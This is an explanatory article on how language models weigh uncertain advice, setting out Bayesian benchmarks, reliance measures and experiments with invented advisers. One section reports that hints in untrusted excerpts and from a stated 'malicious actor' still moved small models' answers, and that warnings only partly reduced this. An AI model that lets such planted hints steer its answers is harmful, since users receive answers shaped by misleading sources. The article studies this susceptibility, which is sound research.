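# How language models use noisy information and stated confidence

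## What does it mean to rely on uncertain information to the right degree?

Language models increasingly act on information from elsewhere, such as search results, the output of software tools, sensor readings, forecasts, and reports from other models. Any of it can be wrong, and some of it comes with a number indicating how much to trust it. The *source* is whatever supplies the information, and the *receiver* is the model that has to make the decision. Calibrated reliance means letting the information change the decision by as much as its reliability warrants. In simple cases, probability theory determines that amount exactly.

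Suppose a model is 60% sure that the answer to a two-option question is B. An adviser who is right 70% of the time answers A. How sure of B should the model be now?

This is close to a real experiment. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models for the latitudes of cities, with two options each time. When a model had answered b, the researchers told it that another language model, "known to have 70% accuracy" on such questions, had answered a, and they let it change its answer. (The adviser did not exist. The researchers set its answers and its accuracy themselves.)

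### The update in odds

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 60% chance of B gives *prior* odds, those before the advice, of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of this advice if B is true divided by its probability if B is false. An adviser with 70% accuracy answers A in 30% of the cases where B is true and in 70% of the cases where A is true, so the ratio is 3/7. Bayes' rule, in the odds form found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to give the *posterior* odds, those after the advice. Here they are 1.5 × 3/7 = 0.64, which is a probability of 39%, so the model should now lean slightly towards A.

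The same sum for other advisers who answer A:

| Adviser's accuracy | Likelihood ratio for B | Odds of B afterwards | Probability of B afterwards | Change in log-odds of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 3/7 | 0.64 | 39% | −0.85 |
| 95% | 1/19 | 0.08 | 7% | −2.94 |

Advice from the 50% adviser is no better than a coin flip and should change nothing, while advice from the 95% adviser is nearly decisive. An adviser who is right only 30% of the time is also informative, because the opposite of its answer is usually right. When that adviser answers A, the receiver's confidence in B should rise to 78%. Since this receiver is 60% confident in its own answer, it should switch when an adviser who is more than 60% accurate disagrees.

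The last column uses the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into an addition. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, stated the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Alan Turing, with whom Good had worked on wartime codebreaking, measured weight of evidence in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good thought one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment could perceive. The 70% adviser provides 3.7 decibans of evidence, and the 95% adviser provides 12.8.

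Log-odds are useful for studying reliance because the prescribed shift does not depend on where the receiver started. The 70% adviser should move a receiver by 0.85 whether it began at 60% or at 90%. In percentage points, the same advice produces drops of different sizes, from 60% to 39% and from 90% to 79%.

How much advice should shift a belief depends on the number of answer options. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, derived the shift for four-option questions, assuming that an adviser who errs is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers. If the adviser's accuracy is r, the log-odds of the suggested answer should rise by log(3r/(1 − r)). The factor of 3 appears because an adviser who errs picks any particular wrong answer only a third of the time. Accuracy of 70% is therefore stronger evidence on a four-option question (a shift of 1.95)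 than on a two-option one (0.85), and the accuracy at which advice is uninformative falls from 50% to 25%.

The figures in the table assume that the adviser is equally accurate whichever answer is true, and that its mistakes are independent of the receiver's. The second assumption is doubtful in the latitude experiment, because the researchers told the model that the adviser had trained on exactly the same dataset. If the mistakes were independent, the receiver and adviser would both be right on 42% of questions. If the mistakes overlapped so that both were right on 50%, the receiver alone would be right on 10% and the adviser alone on 20%, so the probability of B after a disagreement should be 33% instead of 39%. If the receiver were more accurate than its adviser, the same kind of overlap would make B more likely.

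### Reliability, stated confidence and own confidence

"70%" can describe a source's general *reliability*, meaning its record over many claims, or its *stated confidence*, meaning the probability it attaches to this particular claim. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the two separately in its prompts. One sentence gives the source's accuracy on earlier forecasting tasks, either 95% or 55%, and the next gives its probability for a single outcome, between 0.05 and 0.95. A source with 95% accuracy can report 0.50, and one with 55% accuracy can report 0.95. A receiver that uses only one of the numbers will go wrong in at least one of those cases.

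Stated confidence is easy to use when it is *calibrated*. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard definition, using the example of weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster assigns events a 30% probability, about 30% of them happen in the long run. A miscalibrated source can still be useful if the receiver knows how it is miscalibrated. Dawid noted that if it rains after only 20% of the "30%" forecasts, the user might do best to read "30%" as 20%.

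Even when an adviser's probability is calibrated, how far the receiver should move depends on what the adviser had already taken into account. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, defined a well-calibrated expert as one whose probability you would adopt unchanged. That makes sense if the expert has all the relevant information that you have. Suppose the adviser reports "A, 70%" after considering everything that made the receiver lean towards B. The receiver should then put B at 30%, because multiplying the odds as before, to reach 39%, would count the receiver's evidence twice. If the adviser instead started from even odds and looked at separate evidence, 39% is correct.

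The right degree of reliance also depends on the receiver's confidence in its own answer, which supplies the prior. If that confidence is poorly calibrated, the receiver can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still give advice the wrong weight. Suppose a model puts 90% on B in situations where it is right only 60% of the time. When the 70% adviser disagrees, the model will compute a 79% probability for B and keep that answer, but the probability should be 39%.

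That prior can also change when the model has learned nothing new. Kumaran and colleagues took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters, rescaled so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. They then asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the same question again without any advice. Its confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden, but averaged 21 percentage points too high when that answer was visible.

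### Too much, too little, and at the wrong times

A receiver can rely too much on weak information, as when it drops from 60% to 20% after hearing from the 50% adviser. It can also rely too little on strong information, for example by staying at 55% when the 95% adviser disagrees. Research on people and machines has long treated these as opposite failures. Parasuraman and Riley named them misuse and disuse of automation in 1997, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

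Much of that research scores reliance case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts definitions in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These errors are easy to count, but the definitions work poorly when information is uncertain. In the opening example, the receiver does best to switch to A, but B will turn out to be true 39% of the time. The case-by-case definition counts each of those cases as over-reliance, even though switching was the right choice given what the receiver knew.

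In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raised a version of this objection and proposed a replacement. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a decision-maker follows advice when it differs from their own answer. Over-reliance means following such advice more often than an ideal Bayesian would in the same situation, and under-reliance means following it less often. They wrote about people taking advice from AI, but the same definition applies when a model takes the person's place.

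They also distinguished relying on advice too much or too little overall from relying on it the right amount but in the wrong cases. The second problem is easy to miss. For example, the receiver might be 60% sure of B each time and face one opposing adviser of each kind in the table. The best policy keeps B against the 50% adviser and switches for the other two, so it follows the advice in two-thirds of cases and is right 71% of the time. A receiver that follows the advice in a random two-thirds of cases, regardless of accuracy, has the same level of reliance but is right only 55% of the time. Always following the advice would be over-reliance, but it would do better, at 65%. Guo, Wu and their co-authors call the loss from following advice in the wrong cases *discrimination loss*.

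The size of an update can also be right on average but wrong for each adviser. The prescribed shift averages 1.26 in log-odds across the three advisers. A receiver that always shifts by 1.26 matches that average, but it puts B at 30% every time, when the correct values are 60%, 39% and 7%. It relies too much on the coin flip and too little on the near-expert because it doesn't respond to reliability at all.

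Real models can come close to this. The Guo and Pabbaraju team varied the declared accuracy of a source from 5% to 95%, which should have raised the shift by 5.89. The measured shift rose by only 1.46 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4-E2B, and both models still moved towards the suggested answer when the declared accuracy was no better than chance. These models are very small, so the numbers are a poor guide to how larger ones behave, but they do show why an average reveals so little about whether a model relies on information to the right degree.

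When nobody can say exactly how reliable a source is, we can still require a model to update more for a more reliable source than for a less reliable one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard, and most of the 299 American users of language models it surveyed agreed with it. The receiver that always moves by 1.26 fails even this test. The test is only a minimum, because a receiver can pass it and still overreact to every source.

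### When a confidence score helps

Calibration alone guarantees very little about how useful a confidence score is. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a model that attaches one constant score to all its outputs. DeGroot described two well-calibrated forecasters at opposite ends of the scale, a perfect one who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right, and a useless one who just repeats your own prior. They differ in how much their forecasts vary with the truth, which DeGroot called refinement.

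Suppose a source answers 70% of two-option questions correctly, a receiver working alone answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If the source states 70% confidence in every answer, its scores are calibrated but give the receiver no information beyond the source's overall accuracy. The receiver should always use the source's answer, and will be right 70% of the time.

If the source instead marks half of its claims "90%" and the other half "50%", and both figures are accurate, its overall record is still 70%. But the receiver can follow the claims marked 90% and rely on its own judgment for the rest, which makes it right 75% of the time. Anyone could turn this source into the first one by replacing every score with 70%, but no one could recover the separate scores from the first source alone. DeGroot showed that a source that is more refined in this sense is at least as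 good for every decision.

The receiver gains the five extra points only if it acts on the scores. If it follows every claim regardless of score, it is back at 70%. The same happens if it takes inflated scores at face value. If the source writes "80%" on claims that have only a 50% chance of being right, the receiver will compute 27% for B and switch away from it, even though its own judgment was better. With Dawid's correction, it would recover the full 75%. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal decision-maker never expects to lose from free information, but that guarantee does not extend to a receiver that weighs the information badly.

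### What the receiver has to go on

Outside experiments, a model seldom gets a percentage for how reliable its information is. Lin and colleagues list unreliable software interfaces and contradictory search results among the external sources of uncertainty for agents, which are models that act over many steps. Other agents are another source, because a model that accepts a confident claim from another model takes on the uncertainty behind it, often without knowing where the claim came from. A search result typically names its source but gives no accuracy figure. Ashkinaze and colleagues reproduced that situation by telling models what a named news site had reported, so the models had to judge the site's reliability from their own knowledge. Sensor readings and other measurements come with a margin of error instead, and the ideal receiver gives more weight to the more precise reading.

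When no number exists, the receiver has to estimate the likelihood ratio itself, which is a separate skill. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that tries to do this. A language model scores each new piece of evidence from 0 to 10 for each of the two possible outcomes. The system adds 0.5 to both scores, takes the logarithm of their ratio and adds the result to its running log-odds. Scores of 7 and 3 would give a shift of 0.76, slightly less than the shift from a 70% adviser's advice. The developers also tried asking the model for the log-ratio directly, but the resulting weights were inflated, often had the wrong sign, and made the forecasts uniformly worse.

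## How is calibrated reliance measured?

To measure reliance, researchers first record how likely a receiver is to give each answer to a question unaided. They then add a piece of information, varying only its reliability, and repeat the measurement. Finally, they compare the change with a benchmark, usually Bayes' rule.

The latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues follows this pattern. The invented adviser agreed with the model, disagreed with it, or gave no answer, and its stated accuracy was one of six values from 50% to 100%. The model's own first answer was either visible or hidden. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the resulting 36 versions. The versions without advice provide a baseline for how often the model changes its answer because of random sampling or a small change in the prompt. Only changes beyond that baseline are responses to advice.

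### How far the answer moves

In research on people, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a revision covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who guesses 100 km, hears 200 km and settles on 140 km has a weight of advice of 0.4.

People tend to give advice too little weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, whereas the best weight is 0.5 if the two estimates are independent and equally accurate. The weight was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

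*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) found much the same when people judged the direction of moving dots. Participants gave the artificial advisers a weight of only 0.36, although the advisers were on average as accurate as they were. When the adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, participants' final answers were right 12 percentage points less often than those of a Bayesian model with the same information.

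The right weight is not always one half, though. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use the standard formula for independent, normally distributed errors, which makes the ideal weight

(receiver's error variance) / (receiver's error variance + adviser's error variance).

The weight on the advice should be 0.8 if the adviser's typical error is half the receiver's, and 0.2 if it is twice the receiver's. A weight of 0.39 is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second.

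The measure also becomes erratic when the advice nearly matches the first estimate, so Zonca and colleagues dropped trials where the two were less than 5 degrees apart. Researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which groups people who reacted against it with people who ignored it. Averages can also hide how people use advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people often don't adjust at all, occasionally adjust by a middling amount and sometimes adjust fully. An average weight of 0.5 could come from someone who always splits the difference, or from someone who copies the advice half the time and ignores it otherwise. These strategies differ in accuracy, because averaging two independent, equally accurate estimates halves the expected squared error compared with picking one of them.

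Many experiments on language models use questions with a fixed set of answers, where there is no distance to cover. Here the log-odds shift does the same job. If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the suggested answer before and after the advice,

log-odds shift = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)).

Researchers can plot this shift against the one that Bayes' rule prescribes at each stated accuracy. An ideal receiver produces a line through zero with a slope of 1. A lower slope means that the receiver responds too weakly to differences in reliability. A positive shift where the prescribed shift is zero means that it moves towards worthless advice. (The figures for Qwen 3.5-2B in the previous section amount to a slope of about 0.25.)

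The log-odds shift works badly near certainty. If a model gives the same answer in all 500 samples, its estimated log-odds are infinite. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues added half a count to each side, which caps the log-odds at 6.9. A model that already gives the suggested answer in 95% of samples starts at 2.9, so its measured shift can't exceed 4.0, however strongly the hint affects it. It is safer to average shifts only for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%.

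A separate slope shows whether the receiver keeps its own prior. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compare the suggested answer with a rival answer and write

final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + push from the evidence.

A Bayesian receiver gives its prior log-odds full weight (w = 1). If w is smaller, the receiver discounts its prior, and the shift in log-odds depends on where it started. For example, with w = 0.5 and a push of 2 from the new information, a receiver moves up by 4 from prior log-odds of −4, by 2 from zero, and not at all from +4. The average shift therefore depends on which questions the researchers chose.

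Kawada and Kellis found values of w between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems, while a similar fit by Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues gave 0.9 to 1.1. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also measured the models' answers differently. Kawada and Kellis read the probability of each answer directly, while Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues counted final answers after the model had reasoned in writing. It isn't clear how much of the gap is due to this difference in measurement.

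The benchmark also depends on how the source errs. The four-option formula in the previous section assumes evenly spread errors. In Kawada and Kellis's general version, the prescribed shift towards an answer is log(r/(1 − r)) minus the logarithm of the chance that a mistaken source would give that answer. If an adviser is right 70% of the time and 90% of its errors fall on the answer it has just given, the shift is 0.95, compared with 1.95 for evenly spread errors. A calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, might be making this kind of predictable error.

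Kumaran and colleagues also divided the observed change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes for each trial. A receiver that drops from 60% to 50% when it should drop to 39% has a ratio of 0.48. The ratio is easy to read, but it is unreliable for weak advice. A 55% adviser should move this receiver by only 5 percentage points, so a drop of 20 points gives a ratio of about 4, and a few such trials can dominate an average. For a 50% adviser, the ratio is undefined because the prescribed change is zero, even though any change in confidence in response to that adviser is a mistake.

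### Which answer the receiver gives

Many studies record only the final answer. The simplest measure is the *adoption rate*, the share of trials in which the receiver gives the source's answer. Kawada and Kellis measure it separately for correct and incorrect suggestions. They also use separate trials to measure how often the model solves the problem alone and how often it correctly judges a suggested answer. Without the solo trials, an adoption rate is hard to interpret. If a model answers 137 in half of its trials after a calculator returns 137, but would have given that answer in a fifth of them without the calculator, the calculator's output accounts for only 30 percentage points of the adoption rate.

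The *override rate* deals with this by counting adoptions of wrong answers only on items that the receiver gets right unaided. Its complement in research on people is *relative self-reliance*, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses to measure how often people keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. The paper also uses *relative AI reliance*, which is how often people switch when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. This second measure is needed because a receiver that ignores all advice scores perfectly on the override rate and relative self-reliance. All three measures leave out cases where the advice matches the first answer. Agreement should still make the receiver more confident, and the log-odds shift can measure that.

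A low override rate is not always desirable. The ideal receiver in the opening example switches whenever the 70% adviser disagrees, so its override rate is 100%.

When two sources contradict each other, researchers can swap their track records and see whether the receiver's choice changes. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, have one source support answer A and another support answer B. They then compute

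change in choice = P(chooses B when B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B when A's source has it).

If a model chooses B 80% of the time in the first situation and 30% in the second, the difference is 50 percentage points. The reports are the same in both situations, so the difference comes from the records. The scenario leaves the dispute unresolved, so the model's choices can't be scored as correct or incorrect.

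The size of this change does not measure how much weight the receiver gives to reliability. Suppose the two sources have records of 60% and 55% and everything else is balanced. A rational receiver should choose the 60% source every time, which produces a change of 100 points, but a receiver that treats that source as infallible would make the same choices. A change of zero is also ambiguous, because other evidence may reasonably have outweighed the records.

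### What a choice costs

*Regret* is the expected payoff of the best available option minus that of the option chosen, calculated with the probabilities the receiver should hold. In small problems, a program can compute those probabilities and the best option exactly. In the opening example, where the probabilities end up at 61% for A and 39% for B, keeping B has a regret of 22 percentage points, even if B turns out to be correct. Keeping B against the 95% adviser has a regret of 85 points.

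In their 2024 framework, Guo, Wu and colleagues gave a reason to measure reliance by payoffs instead of by how often people follow the AI. If a person and an AI system are equally uninformative, any level of reliance between 0% and 100% earns the same payoff, so even a large distance from the "right" level makes no difference to the outcome.

But regret doesn't measure errors of belief that leave the choice unchanged. The three invented receivers below each start at 60% for B and hear each of the three advisers answer A. The average shift is relative to the Bayesian average of 1.26. The slope is a receiver's shift for the 95% adviser minus its shift for the 50% adviser, divided by the prescribed difference of 2.94.

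| Receiver | B after 50% adviser | B after 70% adviser | B after 95% adviser | Average shift (ideal 1) | Slope (ideal 1) | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 60% | 39% | 7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| X | 38% | 31% | 22% | 0.99 | 0.26 | 6.7 |
| Y | 36% | 19% | 3% | 1.77 | 0.99 | 6.7 |
| Z | 55% | 48% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0 |

Each receiver does best on a different measure. X moves by the right amount on average but hardly distinguishes between advisers. Y responds correctly to differences between advisers but moves too far toward every piece of advice, by about the same amount each time. Z barely moves, but its probabilities always fall on the right side of 50%, so it always makes the best choice.

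Z's success depends on the stakes. Suppose acting on A earns 1 point if A is right and loses 9 if it is wrong, while doing nothing earns zero. Acting is then worthwhile only above 90% confidence in A, and only the 95% adviser justifies that much confidence. Y makes all three choices correctly, but X and Z never act because they never become confident enough. A finding of zero regret therefore applies only to the payoffs the researchers used.

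### Worthless information and wasted information

A regret of 6.7 points is hard to judge without knowing how much the signal could have improved the payoff. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) measures this value of information as the difference between the best expected payoff with the signal (the *rational benchmark*) and the best expected payoff without it (the *rational baseline*).

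In the table, the signal is the adviser's accuracy. Without it, the best strategy is to always follow the advice, which scores 64.5%. Knowing it raises the best attainable score to 71.2%, a gain of 6.7 points. X and Y get none of this gain because they switch to A every time.

The 2024 framework also divides such losses by cause, using the performance of an ideal decision-maker that must follow advice exactly as often as the real one. The gap between the benchmark and that performance is *reliance loss*, and the rest of the loss is the discrimination loss described earlier. X and Y always switch, and no decision-maker that always switches could do better, so their whole loss is reliance loss. The receiver in the previous section that follows a random two-thirds of the advice has no reliance loss, but its discrimination loss is about 2.5 times the value of the information.

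Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, extended this approach to ask whether a decision-maker has already used a signal. Let R(V) be the best expected payoff open to someone who sees the signal V and knows how it relates to the truth. R(∅) is the best payoff from a fixed choice made without any signal. The information value of V is

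IV(V) = R(V) − R(∅).

Now let D be the decisions that an agent actually made. The value that V could still add to them is

ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V together) − R(D).

ACIV stands for agent-complementary information value. It rests on the idea that any information an agent uses must eventually affect its decisions. If an ideal observer who sees those decisions gains nothing from also seeing V, the decisions already contain all the useful information in V.

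Their running example is whether to take an umbrella. The penalty is 50 for carrying one on a dry day and 100 for getting caught in the rain without one. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecast is right 80% of the time whether or not it rains. Without the forecast, the best policy is to leave the umbrella at home, for an average penalty of 30. With the forecast, the best policy is to follow it, which lowers the average penalty to 13, so the forecast is worth 17.

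If an agent always leaves the umbrella at home, its decisions carry no information, so the forecast has an ACIV of 17. The agent had useful information available and didn't use it. ACIV is zero for an agent who follows the forecast, but it is also zero if the forecast is no better than a coin flip. The information value distinguishes these two cases because it is 17 for the useful forecast and zero for the coin flip.

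R(D) is the best payoff that someone could obtain by watching the agent, and the agent's own payoff may be far lower. For example, an agent might reverse the forecast, taking the umbrella only when the forecast is dry. Its decisions reveal the forecast perfectly, so ACIV is zero, but its average cost is 52. Detecting this misuse requires comparing R(D) with the agent's actual payoff.

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the measure to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. An AI model's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, compared with about 15% for the decisions of people working alone. When people saw the predictions before deciding, their decisions contained only about 30%, so they left much of the information in the predictions unused.

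A source's accuracy isn't enough to predict how much it can add. For a house-price experiment with 421 participants, researchers built two models with nearly equal accuracy. One used two features that they had made hard for people to interpret, and its predictions could add clearly more to human guesses. It also reduced people's errors slightly more, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0 for the other model.

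The framework works for any mix of human and AI decision-makers, but it requires many cases with a recorded signal, decision and true outcome. With images or free text, researchers also have to train a predictive model to estimate the ideal payoffs, and errors in that model carry over into the result.

### Choices that affect what a result means

Asking for a first answer can change the second one. People remember their first answer, but researchers can keep it from a language model by asking for it in one context and giving the advice in another. In the latitude experiment, models changed their answers in 32.5% of trials when their first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. An experiment that leaves the first answer visible therefore measures attachment to that answer as well as the response to advice. Kumaran and colleagues corrected for this in their ratio by subtracting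 the average boost in confidence from seeing the answer without any advice. Zhang and colleagues also use separate contexts, asking which source has the better record in one request and which answer to choose in another, so that the first question can't prompt the model to use the record.

Researchers also have to decide how to obtain the receiver's probabilities. They can calculate them from the model's scores for each answer, which takes a single run but requires access to those scores. The scores often need rescaling, as in the latitude experiment. Kumaran and colleagues divided Gemma 3 12B's scores by 3.3, which also divides every log-odds shift on a two-option question by 3.3. A raw shift of 2.8 becomes 0.85, which is the shift warranted by advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Whether the model seems to overreact can therefore depend on the rescaling.

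Repeated sampling avoids that problem and suits models that reason before answering, since their reasoning may differ each time. But precise estimates need many samples, which takes a lot of compute. With 500 samples, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.09 for an answer that the model gives half the time. With 20 samples it is about 0.45, more than half the shift that a 70% adviser should cause. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues tested only small models because of the compute needed to draw up to 500 samples per question and condition.

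Researchers who invent an adviser have full control over it, but the accuracy they state for it need not match how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, roughly the level that Kumaran and colleagues aimed for. Advice that always contradicts the model is then right 25% of the time, whether its stated accuracy is 50% or 100%. Such an experiment can show whether the model's beliefs change as they should given the stated accuracy, but not whether using the advice improved its answers.

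Testing that requires a source whose answers are right as often as claimed. Zonca and colleagues built their advisers this way. In one experiment, participants learned each adviser's accuracy from feedback, and in another, the researchers also told them the figures in advance. The underweighting persisted in both, so not knowing how accurate the advisers were doesn't fully explain it.

The measurement also depends on whether the receiver gives a choice or a probability. A forced choice stays the same when the receiver's probability of B falls from 95% to 55%, but flips when it falls from 51% to 49%. A reported probability captures both changes, though a model may not act on the number it reports. Researchers can check whether the probability and the choice agree by asking for them in separate contexts.

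## Do models adjust to a source's stated accuracy?

Most tested models give more weight to a source with a higher stated accuracy, but few give it the right weight. In one of the two most detailed experiments, Gemma 3 12B overreacted to advisers who contradicted it, even when they were no more accurate than a coin flip. In the other, two smaller reasoning models trusted every source a good deal and barely adjusted when its stated accuracy changed. Larger and newer models have done better in some tests, mainly when they could reason before answering.

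### When an adviser disagrees

In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between a city's true latitude and a false one 50% higher or lower. The model chose correctly about 76% of the time. It then saw the invented adviser's answer and stated accuracy, with its own first answer either visible or hidden.

The model changed its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, whether or not it could see its first answer. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer in 85% of trials if its first answer was hidden, compared with 39% if it was visible.

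But did it switch at the right point? A Bayesian receiver gives way when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. The researchers worked out how confident Gemma had to be in its first answer before it switched only half the time, with that answer hidden:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which the model switched half the time | Prescribed weight of the advice (log-odds) | Weight implied by the switching point (log-odds) |
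|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 0 | 1.21 |
| 60% | 92% | 0.41 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 96% | 0.85 | 3.18 |

So the model gave an adviser who was no better than a coin flip the weight that an adviser who is right 77% of the time deserves. It also exaggerated the differences between advisers. The implied weight rose by 1.97 from the first row to the last, when it should have risen by 0.85. The researchers' rescaling of the model's confidence didn't cause this, because the switching points would be even higher without it.

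After opposing advice, with the first answer hidden, the model's final confidence in that answer averaged 30 percentage points below the Bayesian value. After agreement, it averaged only 5 points above. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the model is specifically oversensitive to contradiction, but part of this contrast comes from the percentage scale. Suppose a receiver is 80% confident and treats an adviser that is 70% accurate as if it were 96% accurate. Its confidence will end up 9 points too high if the adviser agrees and 49 points too low if the adviser disagrees, although the error in log-odds is the same. After agreement, this receiver's confidence would change by 1.8 times the Bayesian amount, while Gemma's changed by 1.1 times on average, so some of the asymmetry is probably real.

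When the model could see its own first answer, it erred in the other direction, and its confidence after opposing advice was 9 points too high. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, the two errors cancelled almost exactly. Its confidence after opposing advice was 34 points too low when its first answer was hidden, but within 1 point of the Bayesian value when the answer was visible. Someone who tested this model only with the answer visible would have concluded that it weighs advice very well.

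The model's attachment to a visible answer seems to depend on whose answer it is. When the prompt attributed the answer to another language model, Gemma 3 12B changed it 33% of the time, about as often as when no answer was visible (31%). Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. In a task that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the displayed answer in 75% of those trials, compared with 9% when the displayed answer was its own.

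GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice, and it switched answers almost as often when it could see its original answer (84% of trials) as when that answer was hidden (88%). OpenAI's o1-preview behaved more like Gemma, switching in 36% of trials with its answer visible and 82% with it hidden, but its confidence scores weren't available. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication on current ones, so it is unclear whether newer models still overreact to an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%. Later work does support the finding that models favor their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

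### A professor, a dog and a predictor

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues tested three reasoning models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters on MMLU, a standard set of four-option exam questions. In the simplest version of the test, they added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", then replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". They chose X regardless of whether it was correct.

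In a second version, which only Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B took, the hint came from a predictor with a declared accuracy. The prompt also said that the predictor's errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, so the four-option formula applies exactly. At a declared accuracy of r, the log-odds of X should change by

log(3r/(1 − r)).

This is zero at 25%, where the predictor is guessing, and negative below that. The average changes were very different:

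| Declared accuracy | Prescribed shift | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Both models moved towards X even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right.

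Qwen shifts by almost exactly the right amount for a 95% predictor, but it shifts nearly as far for a 75% predictor. An experiment that used only 95% predictors would have found Qwen well calibrated. Gemma's shift is correct at a stated accuracy somewhere between 50% and 75%, too large below that point and too small above it.

The cap on measured log-odds near certainty partly explains the flatness at the top. It can't explain the positive shifts at 25% and below, where the correct response was no shift or a negative one.

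The models could move away from an answer when the hint was explicitly against it. When the professor thought "the answer is not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. When a predictor that is always wrong names X, that also means X is wrong, but the models had to infer this and mostly didn't.

Inverting the formula gives the source accuracy that would justify a given shift. The professor's hints moved Qwen by 3.86 and Gemma by 3.42, which would be justified if the professor were right 94% and 91% of the time, respectively. The dog's hints moved them by 2.40 and 2.08, which would require accuracies of 79% and 73%. In one reasoning trace, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The friend's hints had almost the same effect as the dog's. Hints from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still produced an average shift of 0.44 in both models, which would be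 justified if the actor were right 34% of the time.

Explicit warnings only partly reduced the influence of hints. When Guo and colleagues placed the professor's hint in an excerpt from a question-and-answer page, the hint moved Qwen by 3.67. Adding a sentence that called the excerpt untrusted and told the model not to rely on it reduced the shift to 1.71. The same warning cut the effect of the dog's hint from 2.01 to 0.99.

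Models ranked the professor above the dog, and other experiments with verbal labels also find that models rank sources sensibly. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that wrong endorsements reduced accuracy more as the endorser's expertise rose, from 2 percentage points at the lowest level to 36 at the highest. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), a person and another language model gave conflicting advice. When models changed their answer, the odds that they moved to the person's side were 14 times as high if the person was described as an expert instead of a friend. But ranking sources correctly is much easier than giving each the right weight, and an expert label also makes an expert's mistakes more harmful.

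### Could the models be right to doubt the number?

The benchmark assumes that the receiver believes the stated accuracy, but a sensible receiver might doubt it. The person who wrote the prompt could be mistaken or lying, or the figure could come from easier questions. Responding about the same way whatever the stated accuracy might therefore be reasonable caution.

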